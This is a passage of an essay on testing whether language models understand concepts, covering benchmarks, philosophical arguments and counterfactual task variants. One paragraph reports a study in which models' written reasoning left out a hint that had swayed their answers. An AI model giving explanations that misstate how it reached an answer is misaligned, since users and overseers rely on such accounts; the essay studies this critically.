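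The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody gave the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. An appendix shows mistakes that, in the researchers' judgement, people who understand the concept would not typically make, but these are selected examples. The models misclassified 27.5% of the examples, which would be strong evidence that they fail differently from people if people who could define the concepts misclassified 3%, but weak evidence if those people misclassified 20%. People would probably do well on rhymes and syllables, but their performance on payoff tables is much harder to guess.

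Without that baseline, the experiments don't establish that potemkins are unique to machines. They do show that, for these models, a correct definition was a poor predictor of correct use. Inferring understanding from an exam pass therefore requires evidence that the exam predicts correct use in models, not just in people.

### Whether newer models still show the gap

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Those trained to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better than the others. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had a lower potemkin rate than DeepSeek-V3 for classifying (0.47 against 0.57) but a higher one for editing (0.52 against 0.36).

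The best evidence on recent models comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*. They wanted to separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it. This is difficult with ordinary exams because questions that demand more application usually demand different knowledge too. They took questions from Korean benchmarks and listed the facts and rules each one required. A model then wrote new questions that required the same facts and rules but made them harder to apply, and human annotators checked the results.

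In an invented example, a question depends on a rule that customers can return goods within 14 days. At one level, the model must work out from the facts of a case whether the customer met the deadline. At the next level, a second rule seems to apply, such as an exception for opened software, and the model must decide which rule governs the case. The table shows accuracy for the 30 source questions that yielded new questions at both levels.

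| Model | One rule to apply | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% |
| K-EXAONE | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Solar Open | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 33.3% | 20.0% |

Seven of the eight models did worse when rules competed, although the knowledge required was the same. A.X K1 fell to roughly the level of guessing on questions with four or five options. GPT-6.1 Sol showed no drop, so language models can avoid the gap, at least on questions like these.

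The test used only 30 source questions, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's drop of 11.6 points corresponds to three or four of them, and the test could have missed a small gap for GPT-6.1 Sol. Kim and colleagues also started with questions that at least two of the three Korean models (A.X K1, K-EXAONE and Solar Open) had answered wrongly, and kept only new questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong. This selection lowers some of the scores, so they don't show how these models would do on ordinary questions. The test also compares easier with harder application, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues compared stating a concept with using it, and none of this work repeats the 32-concept benchmark on current models.

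In mathematics, the published evidence concerns older and smaller models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, took textbook exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors and asked it to describe the concept involved, which it did correctly in most cases. For example, it could state the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations, but it misjudged a problem that swapped the numerator and the denominator. *CORE* gives no percentages for this check, which covered only exercises the model had failed. The check therefore shows that a model can state a concept correctly and still misapply it, but not how often this happens.

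Gao and colleagues also tested smaller models on 1,110 multiple-choice questions about mathematical concepts. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% correctly. Its score fell to 45.9% when a question counted only if the model got it right in the original order and in three others. Gao and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of shallow heuristics. But any system that sometimes errs will score lower when it has to be right four times. If errors were independent, a system that is right 74.3% of the time would pass only about 30% of the questions, so the model was more consistent than independent errors would predict.

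### Whether prompting closes the gap

If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a suitable prompt might help. Saxena and colleagues tested this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One of their benchmarks, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something important, such as a hidden defect in a grocery item. The model must say whether the character knows about the problem, predict what the character will do, and judge whether that behaviour is reasonable.

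Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of mind in 99.4% of cases but predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, which suggests that the model made a systematic error. When the researchers reviewed failures, they observed one such error, which was predicting behaviour from the facts of the story instead of from what the character knew.

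Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. That accuracy reached 69.7% when the researchers also adjusted a small number of the model's parameters on a related question before each test. Much of the failure was therefore recoverable. However, showing the model a solved example raised its prediction accuracy to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%, so help with one use of a concept can harm another.

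The size of the gap also depends on the test. Across three models, the gap between recognising a mental state and applying it ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 points on SimpleToM but was never more than 8.5 points on another benchmark, OpenToM. On a third benchmark, one model did better at applying than at recognising. The models were fairly small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and the study leaves open whether the leading models behave the same way.

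Supplying the relevant facts in the prompt also helped on the Korean questions, but less so where rules competed. With those facts, every model except Aya Expanse 32B scored at least 83.3% on questions with one rule to apply, and between 62.7% and 94.3% on questions with competing rules. Explaining how the rules related to one another then added 2.9 to 15.3 points across all eight models. The remaining errors are hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

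A small study of economic reasoning shows how easily a prompt can seem to close the gap between naming a principle and applying it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) gave two models problems about shops competing over location and price, and scored principle and execution separately on three of them. On those three, GPT-4.1-mini named the right principle in 29.6% of its responses and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini named it in 37.0% and applied it correctly in 18.5%. When a prompt asked for principles, predictions and a decision in separate phases, GPT-5-mini's score for naming the principle fell to 25.9% and its score for applying it rose to 25.9%. Singh concludes that the gap had closed.

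Each of these percentages is based on 27 responses. Correct execution rose from five responses to seven, while correct naming fell from ten to seven, so the two rates met partly because the model got worse at naming the principle. The totals were equal, but they didn't come from the same responses, since Singh's table lists a gap of 14.8% under this prompt, which is four responses that named the principle but failed to apply it.

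Even when prompting produces a large gain, the prompt may be supplying part of the reasoning. A reminder of what a character believes gives the model the step it had been leaving out. Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.2% with that reminder, but someone else had to notice that the step was needed. A user who doesn't provide the reminder should expect something closer to 28.9%.

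## What structural understanding means

A model that defines the haiku correctly but accepts a poem with an extra syllable has some knowledge of haikus. Whether it understands them depends on what understanding is, which philosophers have mostly asked about people and scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. For example, someone can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. Understanding involves connections, and on one influential view, a person who understands something grasps its dependence relations, which are the ways one thing results from another or varies with it. Causes are the most familiar example, but a theorem also depends on the steps of its proof, and a customer's change depends on the price.

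### Why more facts may not help

Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines getting into his car and finding every gauge dead. A mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is faulty. Grimm now has good reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but he doesn't grasp how a faulty switch could have this effect. Being told more facts of this sort may not help, just as a student can accept every step of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see why the theorem follows.

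Grimm draws on the philosopher James Woodward to explain what is missing. On this account, someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can say what would have happened if things had been different. A good mechanic could say whether the same fault would also stop the headlights, or whether a new battery would bring the gauges back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanics who understand engines can also make sense of engines they have never seen.

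This ability comes in degrees. As a reviewer of Grimm's paper pointed out, even the puzzled driver can work out that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been good. The mechanic can answer far more questions about the same car. How well someone understands a domain therefore depends on the range of such questions they can answer, and how accurately.

### Kepler's laws and Newton's laws

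The history of astronomy shows how structural understanding differs from reliable prediction. Babylonian astronomers predicted the positions of planets from records of their past positions. Mars, for example, repeats nearly the same motions in the sky every 79 years, so a record from 79 years earlier gives a fair forecast.

Between 1609 and 1619, Johannes Kepler published three laws that do much better. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third law relates the time *T* that a planet takes to complete an orbit to its average distance *a* from the Sun:

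*T*² = *k* × *a*³

Kepler had to take the constant *k* from observations. In 1687, Isaac Newton showed that the laws follow from his laws of motion, together with a force of gravity that weakens with the square of the distance. For a planet much lighter than the Sun, his theory gives

*T*² = (4π² / *GM*) × *a*³

where *M* is the mass of the Sun and *G* is a constant of nature. The two formulas give the same orbital periods for the planets, but Newton's also shows what *k* depends on. With Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, it gives the periods of Jupiter's moons.

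| Question | Records of past positions | Kepler's laws | Newton's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Mars be next month? | Fair answer | Good answer | Good answer |
| How long would a planet take to orbit the Sun at four times the Earth's distance? | No answer | 8 years | 8 years |
| How long would a year last if the Sun had twice the mass and the Earth's orbit stayed the same size? | No answer | No answer | About 258 days |
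| How much more strongly would the Moon raise tides at half its present distance? | No answer | No answer | About eight times |

A test made up of questions like the one about Mars would hardly separate Kepler's laws from Newton's, however many it contained. The question about a more distant planet shows that Kepler's laws already capture some dependence, so the contrast is one of degree. Kepler himself suspected that the Moon's attraction caused the tides, but nothing in his three laws implies it. In Newton's theory, tides arise because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and this difference shrinks with the cube of the distance. That also explains why the Moon raises larger tides than the Sun, although the Sun pulls on the Earth about 180 times as strongly. (Researchers have since used orbits to test what a neural network learns when it learns to predict.)

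A system can also predict well without understanding what depends on what. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one. A forecaster who knew only the correlation could predict storms well for years and still think that moving the needle would bring one on.

Newton's theory is not exactly true. Mercury's orbit, for example, turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. This raises the question of whether understanding requires truth. According to Grimm, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig requires the beliefs that make up an understanding to be true. Catherine Elgin disagrees, because scientists understand gases partly through laws that describe ideal gases, which don't exist. Elgin's view seems more workable for testing, since an approximation can correctly answer many questions about what would happen if things were different. An evaluator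 still has to decide how accurate the answers need to be.

### Fluent explanation

A satisfying explanation is weak evidence of understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Carl Hempel was wary of the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can relieve someone's puzzlement as well as a good one. Henk de Regt later argued that people can have the feeling of understanding without understanding, and the reverse. The psychologist Frank Keil has shown that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be badly wrong.

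A person may also understand something without being able to explain it well. Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* gives the example of a skilled chess player who sees the relations on a board at a glance but can't say how. Linda Zagzebski would find this harder to accept for a subject such as the American Civil War, where it seems odd to say that someone understands the war if they can't describe how its parts relate.

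Language models produce fluent explanations easily, so the gap between an explanation and how the answer was reached matters more for them. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) describes an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which a hint about the answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, swayed models' answers. The models' written reasoning presented a logical path to the answer and left out the hint. Such an explanation may be correct about the subject but wrong about how the model reached its answer.

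### Block's lookup table

If understanding shows in answers, a machine that gave all the right answers would seem to understand. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that it might not. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His subject was intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but the argument carries over to understanding. It runs as follows:

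1. On the behaviourist view, intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the other party says.
2. If a conversation has a time limit and nobody types infinitely fast, there are only finitely many ways it can go.
3. Programmers could therefore, in principle, write down a sensible reply to every possible remark at every point in every possible conversation.
4. A machine that stored this table and looked up each reply would have the capacity.
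5. The machine would not be intelligent.
6. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its replies.

Few people who hear the argument dispute premise 5. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

One reply is that nobody could build the table. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) suggests limiting each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that allows about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ opening remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The paper quotes a 2009 reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who conclude that the argument matters only if Turing meant to define thinking. "Whatever passes the test thinks" might still be true of machines that could actually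 exist. This doesn't undermine Block's own conclusion, because a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But it does mean that no real system can succeed on a wide range of unforeseen questions by using a complete table.

An AI system might owe its success at a task to a large collection of partial rules. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block took this as a warning that a more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost any judge.

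Rules of this kind can cover questions that nobody has stored. In the notebook problem (three at 4 dollars each, paid for with 20 dollars), two crude rules give the right change: multiply the two smaller numbers, then subtract the result from the largest. They work for any whole-dollar price and any number of notebooks, so they would pass a test with new numbers. Suppose instead that the question gives the 8 dollars of change and asks for the price of one notebook. Following the rules gives 20 minus 24, or minus 4, when the answer is 4. A programmer could add a rule for that case, and then another for the next failure.

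Nobody knows how far such a patchwork could go. McDermott complains that people start from Block's table, which is complete by definition, and conclude that a clever programmer always has enough tricks available, which nobody has shown. Still, the notebook rules show that a new question is a good test only if it is new in a way that makes the narrower rules fail.

McDermott also disputes the premise that the table would lack intelligence. Suppose a program modelled a human mind in full. An automatic procedure could compute its response to every possible input in advance and store the results, producing a table like Block's. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott sees no grounds for ruling out that the table, as an optimised version of the program, has them too. A defender of Block can answer that the thinking took place when the procedure computed the entries, and that looking one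 up is more like reading out an old letter. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) went further than Block, who thinks the right kind of information processing makes the difference. Searle argued that running a program, whatever its kind, is never enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The replies would satisfy a native speaker, yet the person understands none of them.

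According to the systems reply, the person is only one component, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, work entirely in their head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised rules would give this person a second set of abilities, which their English-speaking side knows nothing about. Neither camp has found an observation that would settle the dispute.

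Kim thinks much of the appeal of Searle's argument comes from picturing a fixed rulebook whose symbols have no systematic relation to one another. Modern systems don't fit this picture, because they learn from data and form internal representations in which related things have related positions. This is a fair point about the intuition, but Kim is perhaps too quick to say that Searle's rulebook captures nothing of the world's structure. A rulebook that could handle any question about tides would have to encode how they depend on the Moon, unless it listed every possible question with its answer.

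### Ability, process or several dimensions

Some philosophers hold that understanding is just a sufficiently broad ability. Kim attributes a strong version of this view to Daniel Dennett, for whom comprehension consists only of accumulated competences. The view fits how people judge one another, since they trust mechanics with their cars without examining the mechanics' brains. It also explains why understanding comes in degrees.

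Konigsberg objects that with people, behaviour is never the only evidence. When a person reports pain, we also know that they have a nervous system and a childhood much like ours. With a machine, we have to base the whole inference on behaviour. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams has a similar basis, because an exam designed for people relies on people misunderstanding in a limited number of ways.

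Konigsberg holds that understanding depends on the process behind the answers. The same output might come from reasoning, recall of a similar problem or reliance on a superficial cue, and a score doesn't show which of these produced it. Konigsberg thinks no better benchmark could remove this limit, and wants evaluators to supplement behavioural evidence with evidence about mechanisms. They could examine a model's internal activity, disable parts of the model or follow how its abilities develop during training.

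This is right about a single score but overstated as a claim about behaviour in general. Each further answer narrows the field, because the mechanism has to belong to every one of the sets:

*M*(*o*₁) ∩ *M*(*o*₂) ∩ … ∩ *M*(*o*ₙ)

The question about the price of one notebook eliminates both crude rules. Konigsberg's favourite example from psychology also relies on behaviour. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees. This suggested that they were rotating a mental image, although nobody observed the rotation itself. Behavioural tests like these could never rule out a complete table of answers, which could even store response times, but such a table would be too large to store physically.

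Both views can accept that varied behaviour is evidence of the process that produces it. They disagree about whether two systems could give the same answers to every possible question even though only one of them understands.

Kim suggests that the dispute has lasted partly because people treat understanding as a single property. Kim replaces it with three that can come apart:

- **Structural:** how far a system's internal states preserve the relations between things in the world.
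- **Self-modelling:** how far its reports about its own states are caused by those states.
- **Phenomenal:** whether there is any experience involved.

The chess player who can't explain a judgement is strong on structure and weak on self-modelling, at least for that judgement. Kim places current language models fairly high on structure, credits them with limited self-modelling and leaves the phenomenal dimension open. The scheme makes clear which claim someone is defending, but it doesn't settle how much of each dimension counts as "understanding". Kim also concedes that tracking a structure may not amount to grasping it, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

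Machines might also understand in a way unlike ours. In *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer propose a broader science of intelligence that would study distinct modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. An emphasis on process doesn't rule out such differences. Block imagines Martians who behave just like people but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. In a modest parallel, physicists can work out an orbit either from forces or from a principle about the whole path, and both methods give the same answers about what would happen if conditions changed.

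### A criterion for testing

These positions can share a criterion for testing. A system has structural understanding of a domain to the extent that it correctly answers varied questions about what would happen if things were different, including questions that remembered answers and narrower rules would get wrong. In the notebook problem, one such question might be about a shop that gives away every third notebook. Evaluators have to state in advance how wide the domain is and which failures would count against the claim. Otherwise they can narrow the domain afterwards to the questions the system answered correctly.

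Someone who identifies understanding with ability will think that this leaves out only the questions that nobody asked. Block and Konigsberg will say that it leaves out the process itself, so that a patchwork of rules could pass a long test and fail on the next question. Searle would expect the Chinese Room to pass and would say that the test had missed understanding altogether. For Kim, it covers the structural dimension and leaves the other two unmeasured. (Whether understanding requires any self-awareness is a further dispute.)

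Grimm would add that it ignores where the understanding came from. He imagines a man who unknowingly takes a drug and hallucinates that his dog has knocked over a vase, just as the dog really does. The man would answer questions about the accident as well as any witness, but Grimm denies that he understands why the vase fell, because he was right only by luck. Finally, if Mitchell and Krakauer are right about distinct modes of understanding, the choice of questions may be too narrow, because evaluators draw them from dependences that people already know about, and a system could have learned others.

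## Testing understanding by changing the task

If a system shows understanding by correctly predicting what would happen under different conditions, evaluators can test for it by changing the conditions. They take a task the system already does well, change one thing about it and compare the scores.

### What to change and what to keep

Evaluators can keep the structure of a problem and change its surface, for example by turning the notebook problem into one about fuel for a van. They can also change one underlying rule and keep the rest, which makes a counterfactual task where a memorised answer to the familiar task is wrong.

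One example is addition in a different base. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. (In base ten, this is 25 + 56 = 81, or 9 × 9.) A system that had stored the familiar sum would answer 89, while one that understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten.

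The drop in accuracy is the transfer gap:

transfer gap = accuracy on the original − accuracy on the variant

*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) combines both kinds of change in problems about rules that can conflict. Each problem has four variants: one reorders the statements, one adds irrelevant facts and rules, one changes a decisive fact, and one changes which rule takes priority. A solver verifies the correct answer to every version. A system that overlooks changes can do well on the reordered problem but will fail when a decisive fact alters the answer, while a system that reacts to any change will also have trouble with the reordered problem.

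### Why a gap alone proves little

The sum 27 + 62 is harder in base nine than in base ten. It needs no carrying in base ten, but in base nine it needs two carries and has a three-digit answer. Someone who fully understands addition would probably still make more mistakes in base nine. Evaluators therefore have to rule out other explanations before treating a gap in performance as evidence of poor understanding.

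The system may have misunderstood the instruction. A comprehension check tests this with an easier question that depends on the same changed rule, such as which number follows 18 in base nine. The answer is 20, and a system that says 19 is still counting in base ten. If the system passes the check but fails the sums, misunderstanding the instruction is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

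The variant may also require more work than the original task. Evaluators can control for this by comparing it with an original task of the same length and difficulty. For example, 27 + 62 in base nine and 38 + 62 in base ten both take two carries and have an answer written as 100. If a system reliably gets such sums right in base ten but not in base nine, carrying doesn't explain its errors.

Even a well-matched variant may be harder for anyone who is used to the original task, and evaluators can measure how much harder only with a human baseline. If people who do as well as the model on the original lose as much accuracy on the variant, the model's drop is not evidence that it understands less than they do.

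Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell measured such a baseline in 2024 using letter puzzles such as "If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to?" When they shuffled the order of the alphabet, people's accuracy stayed high but GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the shuffled puzzles also required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. So even with a human baseline, a gap between people and models may come from some other ability that the variant requires.

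Finally, the gap may be due to chance. When each variant has a matching original, only the pairs with different results help test this. Suppose a system gets 8 fewer questions right out of 100 after the change. If it got 10 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 2 right that it had previously got wrong, a split this lopsided would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If those numbers were 12 and 4, the gap would still be 8 points, but the probability would be about 8%. *TEMPER* (2026), which rewrites quantitative problems in emotional language, uses this kind of paired test (McNemar's test).

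### Changed rules in 2023

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the method to 11 tasks. They treat a task as a function *f* that depends on an input *x* and on a set of background conditions *w*. Ordinary testing changes *x*, whereas their variants change *w*:

*f*(27 + 62, base ten) = 89

*f*(27 + 62, base nine) = 100

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, when it was prompted to think step by step.

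| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule: score | Transfer gap | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 59.6 | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 48.7 | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 34.2 | 100% |
| Giving the positions of objects in a room | Compass directions turn by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 89.0 | 100% |
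| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule for numbers is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 39.0 | 96.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 16.1 | 97.4% |
| Finding the main subject and verb | The verb comes last | 76.0% | 66.0% | 10.0 | 95.0% |

GPT-4 usually understood the changed rule but still did much worse under it. In chess, its accuracy fell almost to 50%, the same as guessing. The results for weaker models are harder to interpret. Half of the base-nine check questions involved carrying and half did not, so a model that kept counting in base ten would have scored 50%. Claude v1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. Claude's 0.9% on the base-nine sums may therefore mean only that it was adding in base ten.

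More frequent carrying in the base-nine sums doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4's base-ten and base-nine addition. Wu and colleagues chose base-nine sums whose answers differ from the base-ten ones, so every sum has at least one carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base ten have none. But GPT-4 got 98.2% of the base-ten sums right overall, so it must have got at least 97% of those with a carry right.

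The results in other bases also count against difficulty as the whole explanation, because accuracy followed how common a base is in text more closely than how hard it is. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base eight and 74.0% in base sixteen, which are both common in computing, but only 56.5% in base eleven. Sums in base eight need about as much carrying as sums in base nine, and base sixteen uses letters as extra digits, which most people would find awkward.

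There is also evidence that GPT-4 had learned something general. Its accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4% after it saw 16 worked examples. That is well below its 99.9% in base ten, but far too high for a system that could only recite base-ten sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules tended to do better under changed ones, so ordinary scores provide some information about transfer.

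The study has no human baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could adapt to the new rules if they had enough time. That seems likely for base nine, but less so for the task of playing chords on a retuned guitar. They also point out that changing a rule doesn't always prevent a shortcut. If a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, a system could change the word back and recall the original solution.

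### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in math problems but kept the steps needed to solve them. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times, which gave 5,000 new questions. They tested 25 models, showing each model eight solved problems before each question.

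Most models did worse on the new questions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the names affected accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that data contamination might explain some of the decline. They also hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and were instead imitating steps from their training data.

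ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that many of these gaps are too small to support such a conclusion. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3 points. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. In separate tests of each model, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference, three did worse on the new questions and one did better. Comparing the models as a group gave weak evidence of a decline.

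Two of those four significant differences are doubtful. The published table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score and spread on the new questions, although their original scores were 50% and 33%. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have the same score and spread on the new questions. The apparent fall in Gemma-7b's score and rise in Llama3-8b's may therefore be copying errors.

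Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a different calculation. They treat the score on the 100 original questions as exact and test whether the average over the 50 new sets differs from it. Most of the declines are significant on that test, but the researchers accept that those declines are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The critics' approach better fits the broader claim about how models reason, because that claim has to extend beyond those 100 questions. But when the critics test individual models, they treat the original and new questions as unrelated, although every new question comes from one of the originals.

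Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took that connection into account. They ran 20 of the models again and used a statistical model that allows each template to have its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change. We would expect about one by chance if there were no real effect, so some models probably did depend on the original questions, but the problem was much less widespread than the first results had suggested.

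The new questions also contained larger numbers. ICLR Blogposts examined one template whose original question was about 62 toys. The template allowed only totals between 100 and 500, so it could not have produced the original question. The critics estimated that smaller numbers would have raised Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the sums in that template correctly from 82.1% to 86.6%. This 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's whole decline, although it comes from one template.

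Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the dataset. Eight models had shown a significant change, but in four of them it was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers. They also changed the prompts to find out what was going wrong. With phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not always calculate the answers. With gemma-2b, it disappeared when the prompt had the model list the known quantities first. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than learned patterns.

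This second study tested only small, fairly old models. Its results clearly illustrate why the controls matter, but they provide little evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

### Irrelevant details and newer models

Another experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and this produced much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

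GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on these altered questions, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. An ICLR blog post found that every model did significantly worse than on the original questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drops.

A different explanation is that people usually mention things for a reason, so a reader who learns that some items were defective may sensibly leave them out of a total. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tests this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with irrelevant details were not public, so the post uses 945 new ones, with details generated by Claude Opus 4.6. It then uses GPT-5.5 to check whether each detail is irrelevant.

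It kept only 117 of the 945 questions. One acceptable detail was a bulk discount for orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. A rejected one said that reviewers had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. The new experiment reproduced the large drops on the full set, but on the 117 questions that passed the check, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

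GPT-4o's recovery came from the cleaner questions, since the version tested was the same one that had done so badly in 2024. However, a language model filtered the questions, and it may have removed some that mislead models but not people. A second model kept 36% of the same questions, compared with 12% for the first, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Having a group of people answer all 945 questions would show more directly which details are ambiguous.

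Ambiguity doesn't excuse every mistake from 2024. Small kiwis should still be included in a count of kiwis. In another problem, o1-preview lowered today's prices by 10% because the question mentioned that they had been 10% cheaper the year before, although it asked what the customer should pay now. But if many of the other details were ambiguous, the published drops in accuracy overstate how common such errors were.

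Newer systems still struggle with harder changes. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks open-ended questions about the consequences of hypothetical changes and reports that six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, remain far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Establishing a transfer gap requires comparing scores on hypothetical questions with scores on matching questions about the world as it is.

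*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) includes such a comparison for image generators. Its 198 prompts cover 33 rules, each in one or two ordinary versions and four or five changed ones. In one case, gravity pulls objects to the left or upwards. Most models scored poorly under the changed rules, even in scenes that are easy to draw. But models that followed the ordinary rules better also tended to follow the changed ones better, and the size of the drop in score under the changed rules varied a lot. Some of the poor scores therefore reflect a general weakness at following rules as well as dependence on the familiar ones.

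### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Evaluators can also keep the rules the same and make the problem bigger. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 disks need 1,023.

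Models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent this. Near the point of failure, they began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how well the models' reasoning generalises.

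Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed an AI model as co-author. The paper argued that the models had run out of space because the test required them to write out every move. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models could write one. The paper also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the test counted every such puzzle as a failure. Lawsen later said that the paper had started as a joke and contained errors.

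The complaint about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves. The argument about space also applies only to the largest towers. The limit was 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a move takes about 10 tokens, a solution for 10 disks needs roughly 10,000 tokens and fits easily, while one for 13 disks needs about 82,000 and exceeds the limit.

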